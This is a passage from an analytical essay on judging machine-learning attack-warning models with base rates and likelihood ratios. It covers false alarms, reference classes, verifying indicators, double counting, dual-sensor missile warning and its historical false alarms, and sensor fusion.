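The rule is easier to use with odds. A probability of 1 in 1,000 is the same as odds of 1:999, or one week with an attack for every 999 without. The updated odds are the original odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if an attack is coming divided by its probability if none is. The model warns in 90 percent of weeks with an attack and 1 percent of weeks without, so the likelihood ratio of a warning is 90. A warning therefore raises the odds from 1:999 to 90:999, which is a probability of 90 in 1,089, or again 8.3 percent.

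Suppose a crisis develops and the prior probability (the probability before any warning) of an attack in the coming week rises to 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9. If the model's error rates are the same in a crisis, a warning still multiplies the odds by 90, making them 10 to 1. A warning is then right about 91 percent of the time.

| | 10,000 weeks of all kinds | 10,000 crisis weeks |
|---|---|---|
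| Attacks | 10 | 1,000 |
| Attacks the model warns of | 9 | 900 |
| False alarms | about 100 | 90 |
| Share of warnings that are right | 8.3% | 91% |
| Risk of attack in a week without a warning | 0.01% | 1.1% |

As the last row shows, a week in the crisis in which the model gives no warning is still about eleven times as dangerous as an average week. A warning that puts the risk at 8.3 percent may also justify some inexpensive precautions, because that risk is 83 times its usual level.

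Catching all ten attacks would raise the share of warnings that are right only from 8.3 percent to 9.1 percent. Reducing false alarms helps far more, but the reduction has to be drastic. For half of the warnings to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 percent to 0.09 percent. For nine in ten to be right, it would have to fall to 0.01 percent, or one false alarm in about 192 years, a rate no state could check against the history of its own border.

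### Base-rate neglect

Psychologists use the term base-rate neglect for the mistake of judging how likely an event is from a test's error rates without considering how common the event is. Someone who hears that a model has a 1 percent false-alarm rate may well make this mistake and conclude that its warnings are 99 percent certain.

*Provocative radio transients and base rate bias* (Hair, 2012) gives a more extreme example, the search for radio signals from alien civilisations. In it, a telescope collects a million signals, of which 10 are artificial, and an algorithm misclassifies 0.1 percent of each kind. The algorithm finds essentially all 10 artificial signals but also labels about 1,000 natural ones as artificial, so only about 1 percent of its detections are right. If the error rate were one in a million, roughly nine in ten detections would be right.

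Hair attributes the mistake to confusing two failure rates that are not necessarily connected. In the border example, the model warns in 1 percent of the weeks without an attack, but 92 percent of its warnings are false. The two figures would be close only if attacks occurred in about half of all weeks.

### Which weeks to count

A base rate is always a rate within some group of cases, called a reference class. The staff could count all weeks, only weeks of political tension, or only weeks when the neighbour had troops massed at the border. Suppose the 10,000 weeks break down like this:

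| Reference class | Weeks | Attacks | Base rate | Share of warnings right, at a likelihood ratio of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weeks | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 8.3% |
| Weeks of tension | 800 | 8 | 1% | 48% |
| Weeks with troops massed | 60 | 6 | 10% | 91% |

All three base rates are correct. A week with troops massed belongs to all three classes, so an analyst could truthfully defend any figure in the last column.

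The argument for the narrow class, which counts only weeks with troops at the border, is that the staff knows the troops are there, and counting all weeks ignores that. If an army has just arrived at the border, an official who dismisses a warning because "attacks almost never happen" is using the wrong class.

The drawback of narrow classes is that they contain few cases. Few states have been attacked six times on one border, so most have to use cases from other borders and decades. If 2 out of 20 comparable build-ups ended in attack, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 32 percent. Somebody also has to decide which build-ups are comparable, and people remember the ones that ended in war much better than the ones that dispersed, so a list compiled from memory will tend to make the base rate too high.

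Analysts can also easily confuse the chance of attack per build-up with the chance per week. If 10 percent of build-ups end in attack and a typical build-up lasts ten weeks, the chance of attack in any one of those weeks is about 1 percent. An analyst who enters 10 percent as the weekly figure will conclude that a warning is 91 percent likely to be right, when the correct figure is 48 percent.

The model probably uses troop positions as an input, in which case many of its false alarms will come in weeks when troops are massed. In the table, 54 of those weeks passed without an attack. If 50 of the model's 100 false alarms fell in them, a warning during a build-up would be right only about one time in ten, and it would add almost nothing to what the staff already knew from the build-up itself. The 91 percent figure therefore depends on the model keeping its 1 percent false-alarm rate during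 build-ups, which a developer can establish only by testing it on past build-ups alone.

A sensible staff would use the narrowest class for which it can count the cases honestly and knows the model's error rates, then repeat the calculation for the next wider class. If the two results lead to different decisions, the commander should hear both.

### When the objection is wrong

A well-calibrated model's forecast already accounts for how rare attacks are, because attacks follow about 80 percent of its 80 percent forecasts. People who have learned about base rates sometimes adjust for that rarity a second time. If the model gives an 80 percent chance of attack this week, for example, they might note that attacks begin in only 1 week in 1,000 and multiply the odds of 4 to 1 by 1 to 999, which wrongly lowers the forecast to about 0.4 percent.

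A staff can check whether a model's probabilities are too high overall by comparing their average over a long period with the base rate. If the model is calibrated, the two should match. On this border the average should be about 0.1 percent, so the model can rarely give a high probability. Even if it gave zero the rest of the time, it could give 80 percent in only about 12 weeks out of 10,000. A model that gives 80 percent every few months is either not calibrated or being used on a far more dangerous border.

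But if the developer calibrated the model only on crises and the state runs it every week of the year, its probabilities will be too high in quiet weeks, so the sceptic is partly right.

### Scores from balanced training data

The objection applies fully when someone reads a raw score or an "accuracy" figure as the probability of attack. It also applies to a very common way of training models for rare events.

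If 10 attacks occur in 10,000 weeks, a model can be right 99.9 percent of the time by never predicting an attack, and ordinary training may push it towards this. To avoid this, developers often train on a balanced sample that keeps all the attack weeks and an equal number of quiet weeks, so the model has to learn what distinguishes the two. However, its scores then reflect a sample in which half the weeks contain an attack, while the real rate is one in 1,000.

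A score of 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1, can be corrected for the real rate of attacks with one multiplication. The prior odds in the balanced sample were even, so the likelihood ratio of the evidence is 19. Multiplying it by the real prior odds of 1 to 999 gives 19 to 999, or a probability of about 1.9 percent. If the training sample wasn't balanced, the likelihood ratio is the score's odds divided by the odds of an attack in that sample.

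| Score from a model trained half and half | Real base rate 1 in 1,000 | Real base rate 1 in 100 | Real base rate 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.90 | 0.9% | 8% | 50% |
| 0.95 | 1.9% | 16% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 9% | 50% | 92% |
| 0.999 | 50% | 91% | 99% |

Small differences in score matter most near the top of the range. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a score of 0.99 means a 9 percent chance that the alarm is real, while a score of 0.999 means a 50 percent chance. A screen that rounds both scores to "99%" or "100%" hides this difference.

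The correction works only if the scores were calibrated on the balanced sample and the developer picked the quiet weeks at random. Some developers instead pick quiet weeks that resemble the weeks before an attack, because the model learns more from them. The correction should then use the base rate for weeks of that kind, because using 1 in 1,000 would make the resulting probability far too low. A buyer needs to know the proportion of attacks in the training data and how the developer chose the quiet weeks. A vendor who has already made the correction should say so, because correcting twice would repeat the sceptic's mistake.

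### Accuracy, ROC curves and precision

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is close to useless for judging forecasts of rare attacks. The border model is right in 9 weeks with an attack and about 9,890 without one, so it is 99.0 percent accurate, but never issuing a warning would be 99.9 percent accurate.

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve is a better measure, but it also makes models look better than they are. It plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold the staff could set for issuing a warning. The AUC is the area under this curve, with 1 for a perfect model and 0.5 for guessing. The detection rate is the percentage of weeks with an attack that the model flags, and the false-alarm rate is the percentage of weeks without an attack that it flags. Neither rate depends on how many weeks are in each group, so the curve looks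 the same whether attacks begin in 1 week in 1,000 or 1 in 10.

Suppose the staff lowers the warning threshold to catch the one attack the model still misses, and the false-alarm rate rises from 1 to 5 percent. The model's point on the ROC chart moves slightly to the right and stays near the top-left corner, which represents perfect performance. But false alarms rise from about 100 to about 500, and the share of warnings that are correct falls from 8.3 to 2 percent.

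A plot of precision against recall shows this problem. Precision is the share of warnings that are followed by an attack, and recall is another name for the detection rate. The curve falls steeply when there are many false alarms. Average precision summarizes the curve, and for a model that guesses at random it roughly equals the base rate, which would be 0.001 on this border.

The choice of measure can change which model looks better. Von der Maase lists scores for several versions of VIEWS on African data. Adding geographical data to a version that used past violence raised its AUC from 0.892 to 0.923 but its average precision only from 0.225 to 0.227. Compared with that expanded version, one that used every category of data had a lower AUC (0.913) but a higher average precision (0.245).

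A warning can also represent a low probability. To map hits and misses, von der Maase treated every cell with a forecast above 6 percent as a predicted conflict, because that threshold gave about as many predictions as there had been conflicts in the last month of training data. This is a reasonable way to make a map, but a reader who sees "conflict predicted" probably wouldn't guess that the forecast can be just over 6 percent.

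Von der Maase argues that false alarms in such forecasts may do less harm than misses, because the danger may have been real even though no violence followed. In April 2015, the model was still predicting conflict in parts of north-eastern Nigeria where an army offensive had just driven back the Islamist group Boko Haram. Violence later returned to the region. This is a good argument for an aid agency deciding where to keep supplies, but a weaker defence of a model that forecasts invasions, since a vendor could excuse any false alarm by saying that the danger had been real. Checking the model's calibration over many forecasts would settle whether that excuse is justified.

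A model's precision changes with the base rate of attacks in the data it is run on. A vendor who tests a model on a set of crises may truthfully report a precision of 91 percent, while a buyer who runs it all year round will get 8.3 percent. The detection rate and the false-alarm rate carry over better, though not perfectly, so a staff does best to get those two figures and calculate precision from its own base rate.

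### Watching many borders

A 1 percent weekly false-alarm rate on one border means about one false alarm every two years, which a staff can easily handle. But a large power watches many borders at once. With 50, the same model produces about 26 false alarms a year, and the chance of at least one in any given week is about 39 percent.

Governments usually start with the most dangerous border and add quieter ones, which lowers the share of warnings that are right. If attacks began in 1 week in 1,000 on each of 50 borders, 8.3 percent of the warnings would be right. If they begin that often on only the first border, and in 1 week in 10,000 on the other 49, only about 1 percent of all warnings are right. The staff then gets 26 false alarms a year and a correct warning about once every three and a half years.

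Dividing time or territory more finely has the same effect. A false-alarm rate of 1 percent per day produces seven times as many false alarms as 1 percent per week. The VIEWS prediction challenge uses a grid of 13,110 map cells, so a monthly rate of 1 percent would produce about 130 false alarms every month. Deaths occur in fewer than 53 of those cells in an average month. A buyer therefore needs to know how many units the system monitors and the area and period each one covers.

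False alarms also tend to come in runs, so a hundred weeks of false alarms might be twenty separate scares of five weeks each.

### The cry-wolf effect

Each false alarm does some harm when it happens. It may also make people less willing to respond to the next warning, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Warning staffs have worried about this since long before machine learning. Israel, for example, went on alert in the spring of 1973, and no attack came that spring. Most of the evidence for the effect comes from weather warnings. Weather researchers often use "false alarm rate" to mean the share of warnings that are false. By that definition, the border model's rate is 92 percent, not 1 percent.

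In controlled experiments, false alarms make people less willing to act on later warnings, but the effect is small. For *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2024) recruited 2,000 UK residents to play an online game of ten seasons. In each season, players received 500 points and a forecast, and said how many points they would pay for protection against extreme weather that would otherwise wipe out all 500. One group had accurate forecasts, and about a quarter of its warnings were false. For another group, the researchers inflated the forecasts so that nearly 60 percent of warnings were false. In the last season, everyone received an accurate forecast. Among players who saw a warning that season, the first group offered 330 points on average and the second offered 305.

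Misses also raised offers. A third group, whose forecasts had often failed to warn of extreme seasons, offered more than the first group both with a warning (349 points) and without one (202 against 170). All these differences were small compared with the effect of the forecast probability.

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) also found that showing people the probability helped more than slightly lowering the false-alarm rate. Students managed a town's winter roads, deciding each night whether to pay for salt or risk a penalty five times as large if the roads froze. The researchers varied how readily a computer aid recommended salt, so that between 53 and 68 percent of its recommendations were false alarms. Very high and very low rates both led to worse decisions. Lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference to how well students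 decided or how often they followed the advice, but showing them the probability of frost improved both.

People may trust probability forecasts more than plain instructions because a forecast of a 30 percent chance of ice does not seem wrong when the night stays mild, whereas an instruction to salt the roads does. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* similarly argues that compliance with volcano alerts suffers most when people take them as yes-or-no predictions that keep failing. It suggests presenting alerts as signs of raised risk, as fire-danger ratings do.

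The best wartime evidence suggests that false alarms may not be the main reason people respond less to alerts over time. *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, 2023) uses location data from 17 million mobile devices to track people's movements after more than 3,000 air-raid alerts between March and September 2022. At first people moved quickly to shelter, but the response weakened as the months passed. If false alarms were the cause, the response should have weakened less where fewer recent alerts had been false, but it weakened about as much there. The decline was steeper where people had recently spent more time under alert, which the researchers interpret as fatigue.

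The researchers estimate that the response to alerts prevented casualties equal to 35 to 45 percent of those recorded, and that another 8 to 15 percent would have been avoided if fatigue had not weakened the response after the first months. The researchers could not assign alerts at random, so something else about the places with long alerts may explain part of the difference. Still, the study suggests that even mostly correct warnings could exhaust people if there were enough of them and they lasted long enough.

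Some studies find no cry-wolf effect. About 75 percent of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern states and found that the actual share of false alarms in a person's county did not predict whether they took protective action. Residents underestimated this share, and those who believed that more warnings were false were more likely to take shelter. This is weaker evidence than the Ukrainian phone data because surveys record what people say they do.

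Air traffic controllers are a closer match for a warning staff because they are professionals with their own view of the situation. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 497 automatic alerts that two aircraft were on course to come too close. Forty-seven percent were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. They had often acted before the alert sounded because they were already watching the same aircraft.

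A warning staff with its own indicators might be equally resistant, but the controllers' alerts were right about half the time, so they regularly saw the system work. The staff on the border would see a false alarm about every two years and a correct warning about once every 21 years, so an analyst could easily spend a career there without seeing a correct one.

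## How much does a verified indicator add to a model's warning?

When the model warns the state on the border, the chance of an attack in the coming week rises to 8.3 percent. The staff can then look for indicators that the neighbour is preparing to attack. How far an indicator should move the estimate depends on whether it is real and on its diagnostic value. Verification establishes only that the indicator is real, which is easy to mistake for proof of its diagnostic value.

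### Blood, troops and cancelled training

In late January 2022, less than four weeks before Russia invaded, three US officials said that it had moved blood supplies close to Ukraine. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Russia moves blood supplies near Ukraine, adding to U.S. concern, officials say* (2022), current and former officials considered such concrete indicators critical for judging whether Moscow would be prepared to invade. Euromaidan Press' *Reports about Russian blood supplies on Ukraine border may be psyops* recounts that Ukraine's defence ministry then complained that the claim came from anonymous officials and lacked confirmation, and suggested that such reports might be part of Russia's psychological warfare. Chance's *US officials*, for CNN, reports that a US defence official accepted that the blood was there but questioned its diagnostic value, cautioning that it was not an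 absolute indicator of an invasion.

Few doubted that Russia also had more than 100,000 troops near the border, because commercial satellites had photographed them. But Russia had also massed troops there in the spring of 2021 without invading. A government seeking concessions needs its troops to be seen, but blood is useful mainly for treating casualties and spoils within weeks. The Daily Beast's *Russia moves blood supplies near Ukraine, border report says* noted that the medical build-up had made US officials more worried that Russia was planning an assault, not just using the troops as a negotiating tactic.

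In the example, troops massed on the border before 6 of the 10 attacks. If they also massed there during half of the model's false alarms, a photograph proving their presence raises the estimated chance of an attack only from 8.3 to 9.7 percent. A sharper photograph or a second witness would not raise it further, because the troops' presence is already certain.

In her textbook, Grabo suggests several indicators that might have more diagnostic value. She writes that medical support may differ more between war and peace than any other part of supply, since an army going into combat needs far more drugs, and different ones. Other examples are assigning interpreters and prisoner-interrogation teams to front-line units, and moving soldiers' families away from the border. Changes in training are harder to interpret, and indicator lists often include both an unusually high level of exercises and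 an almost complete halt to them. Intensive training may come months or years before a war, or may only mean that the army wants to be ready. An abrupt halt is usually the more specific sign, because an army on a real alert calls its units back from distant firing ranges.

The Soviet Union showed several of these signs before it invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968. It announced a series of exercises, but its forces held no real ones that summer, and the deployments wrecked their normal training programme. It also took lorries and drivers from civilian work at the height of the harvest. Some analysts thought the divisions around Czechoslovakia were there to put pressure on its government. Grabo thought this could just about explain the troops, but could see no use for the supply build-up except an invasion.

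To calculate a likelihood ratio, we also need to know how often an army moves blood supplies forward or stops training when no attack follows. Grabo tells analysts to ask this, including about crises that subsided, but gives no counts. Any figure for the diagnostic value of moving blood supplies, including the one in the example below, is therefore a judgement.

### From 8 percent to 47 to 90

Suppose the neighbour moves blood to the border before 90 percent of its attacks and in 9 percent of the weeks when the model gives a false alarm. Finding the blood then has a likelihood ratio of 10. The model's warning had raised the odds of an attack to 90:999, and this raises them to 900:999, a probability of 47 percent. The staff might then learn from a separate source that the neighbour has stopped its training. If this also has a likelihood ratio of 10, the odds rise to 9,000:999, a probability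 of 90 percent.

The same sum in weeks, out of the original 10,000, looks like this:

| | Weeks with an attack | Weeks without an attack | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model warns | 9 | 100 | 8.3% |
| Staff also finds blood supplies | 8.1 | 9 | 47% |
| Staff also finds training broken off | 7.3 | 0.8 | 90% |

The checks remove about 99 of the 100 false alarms. They also remove the warnings for nearly two of the nine attacks that the model had caught, because an attacker does not always move blood supplies or stop training before attacking. A state that responded only after both checks succeeded would be right nine times out of ten when it responded, but it would respond to only about seven attacks in ten.

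Verification matters here because a report of blood supplies may be wrong. Suppose sources always report the blood when it is there, but also report it by mistake in 20 percent of the weeks when it is not. An unverified report then has a likelihood ratio of only about 3.4 and raises the chance of attack to 23 percent. Confirming that the blood is there raises it to 47 percent. So verification adds a lot to a doubtful report of a strong indicator, but very little to a report of troops that everybody can see.

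The result also depends on the starting probability. Without the model's warning, finding blood supplies would raise the chance of an attack to only about 1 percent. People who start from different probabilities can accept the same facts and still disagree. NDTV's *Invasion They Saw Coming* reports that the United States and Britain became convinced in late 2021 that Russia would invade, while many European officials and Ukraine's leaders remained sceptical. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, later said that the Americans had withheld nothing that would have changed the sceptics' minds. If he is right, more verification would probably not have helped much.

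### When the staff finds nothing

If the staff looks for blood supplies and finds none, the estimated chance of an attack should fall. How far it should fall depends on how likely the staff was to find the supplies if they were there. In the table below, the neighbour's behaviour stays the same and only the quality of the search changes.

| Chance of seeing blood supplies that are there | Chance of attack if the staff finds them | Chance of attack if it does not |
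|---|---|---|
| 100% | 47% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 47% | 4.9% |
| 10% | 47% | 7.6% |
| 0% | – | 8.3% |

A poor search can therefore produce strong evidence of an attack but hardly any evidence against one. If cloud covered the border all week, the staff has learned nothing and should leave the estimate at 8.3 percent.

The same applies when one check succeeds and the next fails. After finding blood supplies, the staff estimates a 47 percent chance of attack. It then looks for a halt in training and finds none. If it is certain that it would have noticed a halt, the estimate falls back to 9 percent. If it would have noticed one only half the time, the estimate falls to 34 percent.

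Grabo warns analysts against writing "we have no evidence that" when they had little chance of getting the evidence, and suggests listing for readers what may have happened unseen. When a collector abroad reports no troop movements, headquarters needs to know which parts of the country the collector covered. A true negative is an event that normally precedes an attack and that the staff can tell has not happened. Silence can be a warning sign when the adversary is normally noisy, as with the Japanese fleet's radio silence before Pearl Harbor.

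Analysts also misread the lack of an invasion in early August 1968. They had judged that the Soviet forces around Czechoslovakia were ready to invade by about 1 August, and concern eased when they did not do so in the next few days. But the supply build-up was still going on. The Soviet Union did not announce the end of its "rear services exercise" until 10 August, and the invasion began on the 20th. An army still bringing up supplies would be expected to wait, so the delay was poor evidence that it had decided not to invade.

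### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if each new piece of evidence adds information that the earlier evidence did not provide. The most obvious way to break this rule is to use the same evidence twice. For example, the model might warn partly because of a satellite image of bridging vehicles near the border. An analyst then looks at the same image, agrees that it shows bridging vehicles, and reports that imagery has "confirmed" the warning.

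The analyst has ruled out a misreading, which makes the warning somewhat more reliable. If 30 of the model's 100 false alarms came from misread images, and the analyst catches them all, 70 false alarms remain beside the 9 real warnings. The chance of an attack rises from 8.3 to about 11 percent. A staff that treated the confirmation as an independent check with a likelihood ratio of 10 would put the chance at 47 percent.

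Two different observations can also have the same innocent cause. Suppose units leave their barracks before 95 percent of attacks and in only 9.5 percent of weeks without one. Their departure then seems to have a likelihood ratio of 10. But if most of the model's false alarms happen during large exercises, units may have left their barracks in 90 percent of the false-alarm weeks too. In that case, their departure has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.06 once the model has warned, and it raises the estimated probability of an attack from 8.3 to just 8.7 percent. Even if the observation comes from a human source with no connection to the satellite, the exercise that caused the false alarm also explains what the source saw. A staff should therefore ask how often an indicator appears when the model is wrong, which may be much more often than in ordinary weeks.

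Several news reports can come from the same source. VOA carried the Reuters story about blood supplies and The Daily Beast summarised it, so a model that counts articles would have registered three reports from the same three officials. CNN spoke to two senior defence officials, but readers could not tell whether they were among Reuters' three.

To avoid these mistakes, the staff needs to know which inputs the model used, where each came from, and how much each contributed to the warning. A dated list of inputs shows whether the model had already used the image on the analyst's desk. Tracing each input to its origin shows whether two reports come from the same informant or sensor. The developer can measure an input's contribution by running the model again without it.

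Suppose that removing the image lowers the likelihood ratio of the model's output from 90 to 30, so the image had contributed a factor of 3. An analyst who thinks the factor should be 10 should replace the 3 with 10, which gives a likelihood ratio of 300 and a 23 percent chance of attack. Multiplying the original 90 by 10 would count the image twice and give a 47 percent chance.

This test can understate an input's importance. If two inputs carry the same information, removing only one may change nothing, so the developer should also remove related inputs together. Language models are harder to check. A system that searches the news can keep a list of the articles it retrieved, but nobody can readily list what the underlying model learned in training. If the staff can't establish what the model used, it is safer to treat an analyst's confirmation only as ruling out an error and to look for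 new evidence elsewhere.

### Two kinds of sensor

Missile warning offers the clearest example of indicators designed to be independent. *Dual phenomenology* means confirming a missile launch with two types of sensor that work on different physical principles. In the US system, satellites detect the infrared radiation of a burning rocket motor, and ground radars then track the missile as a solid object. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), describes dual phenomenology as a fundamental and critical feature that cross-checks ambiguous data.

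Checking a warning with both infrared sensors and radar works because something that causes a false alarm in one will usually not cause one in the other. Sunlight on clouds can resemble the heat of a rocket motor, but radar detects no object there. In 1960 a warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The moon does not resemble a burning rocket motor in infrared.

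Even a small shared weakness can remove most of the benefit of having two sensors. Suppose a satellite and a radar each give a false alarm in 1 hour out of 1,000, for unrelated reasons. They will both give a false alarm in the same hour about once every 114 years. But if a tenth of each sensor's false alarms come from a fault in something they share, such as a computer that processes both sets of data, they will give a joint false alarm about every 14 months.

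Requiring both sensors to agree also means missing more real launches and confirming an attack later. If each sensor detects 95 percent of real launches and they miss different ones, both will detect only about 90 percent. The radars pick up an intercontinental missile several minutes after the satellites do, and the missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive. A missile from a submarine may arrive much sooner.

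The American system needed its cross-checks constantly. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings or changes to the sensors, and another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America, according to Hart and Goldwater. Four incidents led to a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior officers. No incident had ever reached the final stage, which brings in the president.

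### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon's command centre and at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters took off, and the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war took off without the president aboard.

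Officers checked the sensors directly. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, the radar sites detected no attack and the satellites showed no missiles. The organisation says the satellite data settled the matter after six minutes, while Air & Space Forces Magazine says NORAD officials recognised the error in three. Relations with the Soviet Union were also calm enough for staff to doubt the warning from the start.

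Early press reports blamed a training tape that someone had loaded. In the National Security Archive's slightly different account, software that simulated an attack for a computer test somehow reached the live warning display. In either case, three command posts showed the same warning only because they were all displaying the output of one computer.

In a well-known story about that night, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was called at three in the morning about 2,200 incoming missiles and was a minute from waking the president when another call cancelled the alarm. His military assistant's notes from the time, released in 2020, raise doubts about whether the call took place, and Brzezinski may have mixed up two false alarms.

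At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles launched from submarines towards the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews started their engines. The command telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. The Pentagon's screens then showed submarine-launched missiles.

Within minutes, all the command posts had concluded that the data were false. According to Hart and Goldwater, they did so because no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different data. All the false data had come through NORAD's circuit, but Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon could check the sensors because the satellites and the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles also sent them data directly.

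The cause was a faulty chip in the equipment that sent out NORAD's messages. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip was randomly replacing zeros with twos. When NORAD ran the same configuration again on 6 June to find the fault, the false warning recurred and the bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD then changed the test message to leave out missile numbers. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer that, under most conditions, he should compare NORAD's data with the sensors' data before alerting the bombers.

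Hart and Goldwater insist that the United States was in no way close to launching a nuclear war. But in 1985 congressional auditors at GAO told a committee that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions" in the false warnings of those years. The cross-check clearly worked both times, but there was no real launch for the sensors to detect. During a Soviet missile test, there would have been one. The National Security Archive cites the political scientist Scott Sagan's argument that such a test at the same moment, or a serious political crisis, could have led to a more dangerous response.

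In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and did not report an attack. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, explains that Petrov thought the United States was unlikely to start a war with only five missiles, and that he knew the system was new and little tested. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles. Petrov recalled that the satellites had reported the launches "with the highest degree of certainty" (Sankaran, 2019, *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*).

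Petrov had to decide before a second type of sensor could help, because ground radars could not detect missiles until they rose above the horizon. He relied instead on a rough likelihood ratio, reasoning that a real first strike would hardly ever consist of five missiles, while a malfunction could show any number. He was right, but his argument depended on his belief about how the United States would begin a war, and it would have failed against an enemy that started with a small strike. The alarm could be confirmed as false only after several minutes, when no missiles had appeared on radar or landed.

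On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket rising off the coast of Norway on a path like that of a missile launched from an American submarine. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin and activated the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear strike. Operators tracked the rocket for several minutes until they could tell it was not heading for Russia. It was a research rocket for studying the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews.

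The Norwegian rocket was real, so a second sensor would have confirmed it. Two of the four American threat assessment conferences also began with real objects. One began with an old rocket body falling out of orbit, and the other with four missiles that Soviet submarines fired in training in March 1980, one of which seemed at first to be on a threatening path. In such cases, the staff already know that something is there and need to know what it is and where it is going.

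Confirmation from a second sensor is less useful to the border state than it is in missile warning. Hundreds of missiles heading for a country mean an attack if they are real, so a sensor that confirms them leaves little doubt. A second sensor that confirms an army at the border doesn't show whether the army is there for an exercise. To judge that, the staff needs other kinds of evidence, such as the blood supplies or the state of the neighbour's training.

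### Fusion and the Chinese system

Modern warning systems increasingly combine data from several sensors into one assessment, a process called *fusion*. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026), a study for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, raises the concern that fusion may be replacing dual phenomenology in China. China has built both infrared satellites and large warning radars, so it has the equipment for a two-sensor rule, but the study concludes that it probably does not have one.

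Richter and Tom base this on what Chinese military researchers write about. Many work on machine-learning methods that combine measurements from several sensors to recognise a missile faster. Several analysts expect AI to help separate real alarms from false ones and to give leaders more time. The study also cites an analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, published in 2018, in which the Chinese writers worried mainly about missing an attack, unlike American military analysts. Chinese experts know about false alarms. Writing in the army's newspaper in 2021, one cited the incidents of 1980 and 1983 as a reason not to automate retaliation. But Richter and Tom found many proposals for technical safeguards and few for political or procedural ones.

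The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. It depends largely on the absence of a two-sensor rule from published discussion, and China would be unlikely to publish such a rule for using nuclear weapons even if it had one. Richter and Tom acknowledge that secrecy makes high confidence difficult and that fusing data does not rule out a separate requirement for two sensors. They say evidence of separate algorithms for each type of sensor, or of fused results serving only as advice, would suggest such a requirement.

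There is still a good case for fusion, because requiring each sensor to raise its own alarm throws away information. If a satellite and a radar each have weak evidence of a launch, with a likelihood ratio of 5, neither may reach its threshold, but their combined ratio is 25 if their errors are independent. Fusion can also reduce false alarms. If the satellite's evidence is 30 to 1 for an attack, but a radar that would almost certainly have detected the missiles finds nothing, which is evidence of 100 to 1 against, the combined evidence is about 3 to 1 against an attack. A well-built system could reach that result in seconds. Richter and Tom accept that fusion can also limit the effect of one sensor's errors and keep the system working if a sensor fails.

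Sankaran proposes an AI system that would produce arguments that an alert is false, trained on past false alarms and using other evidence besides the sensors. Its developers could train it on thousands of routine false indications but few serious ones, and those had little in common. Training data from everything up to 1978 would include plenty of odd infrared readings and perhaps no case of test software on a live display. Developers would also have no real nuclear attacks to train on, so they would have to simulate them. Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Prove It Before You Use It* that wrong intelligence about an adversary's missiles would bias this training. If the satellite and radar models both learn from the same faulty simulation, they will share an error even though their sensors work on different principles.

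Fusion can also hide disagreement between sensors. A fused score of 95 percent may mean that two sensors agree, or that the model weights one so heavily that the other's failure to detect anything barely lowers the score. An operator who sees only the score cannot tell which. Falcone and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional American sergeant who used to check each warning against the raw sensor data, until a new machine-learning system made that data inaccessible. The sergeant has less than two minutes to report. In June 1980, officers recognised that the attack warning was false because they could compare NORAD's processed data with what the sensors were sending.

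Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, recommends that decision makers always be able to check an AI's conclusions against independent sources, partly because of automation bias. Higgins also suggests running several algorithms trained on different data. This would protect against a fault in one training set, but if all the algorithms use data from the same satellite, sunlight on clouds could still cause errors in all of them.

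A system can fuse the data and still show each sensor's assessment beside the combined score. The operator gets the speed and sensitivity of fusion, and can also see whether the radar has confirmed the launch, has searched and detected nothing, or could not yet have detected it. This would not work for every weapon, because cruise missiles and bombers give off much less heat than ballistic missiles, so satellites may not provide a second reading.

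## How likely must an attack be before a commander acts?

How likely an attack must be depends on the action the commander is considering. On its own, the model's warning gives the state on the border an 8.3 percent chance of attack in the coming week, which is high enough to justify moving some aircraft but far too low to justify starting a war. Each response has its own action threshold, the probability of attack above which responding that way is better than not doing so. The threshold depends on the response's benefits and drawbacks, so even a perfect forecaster could not supply it.

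### Costs and thresholds

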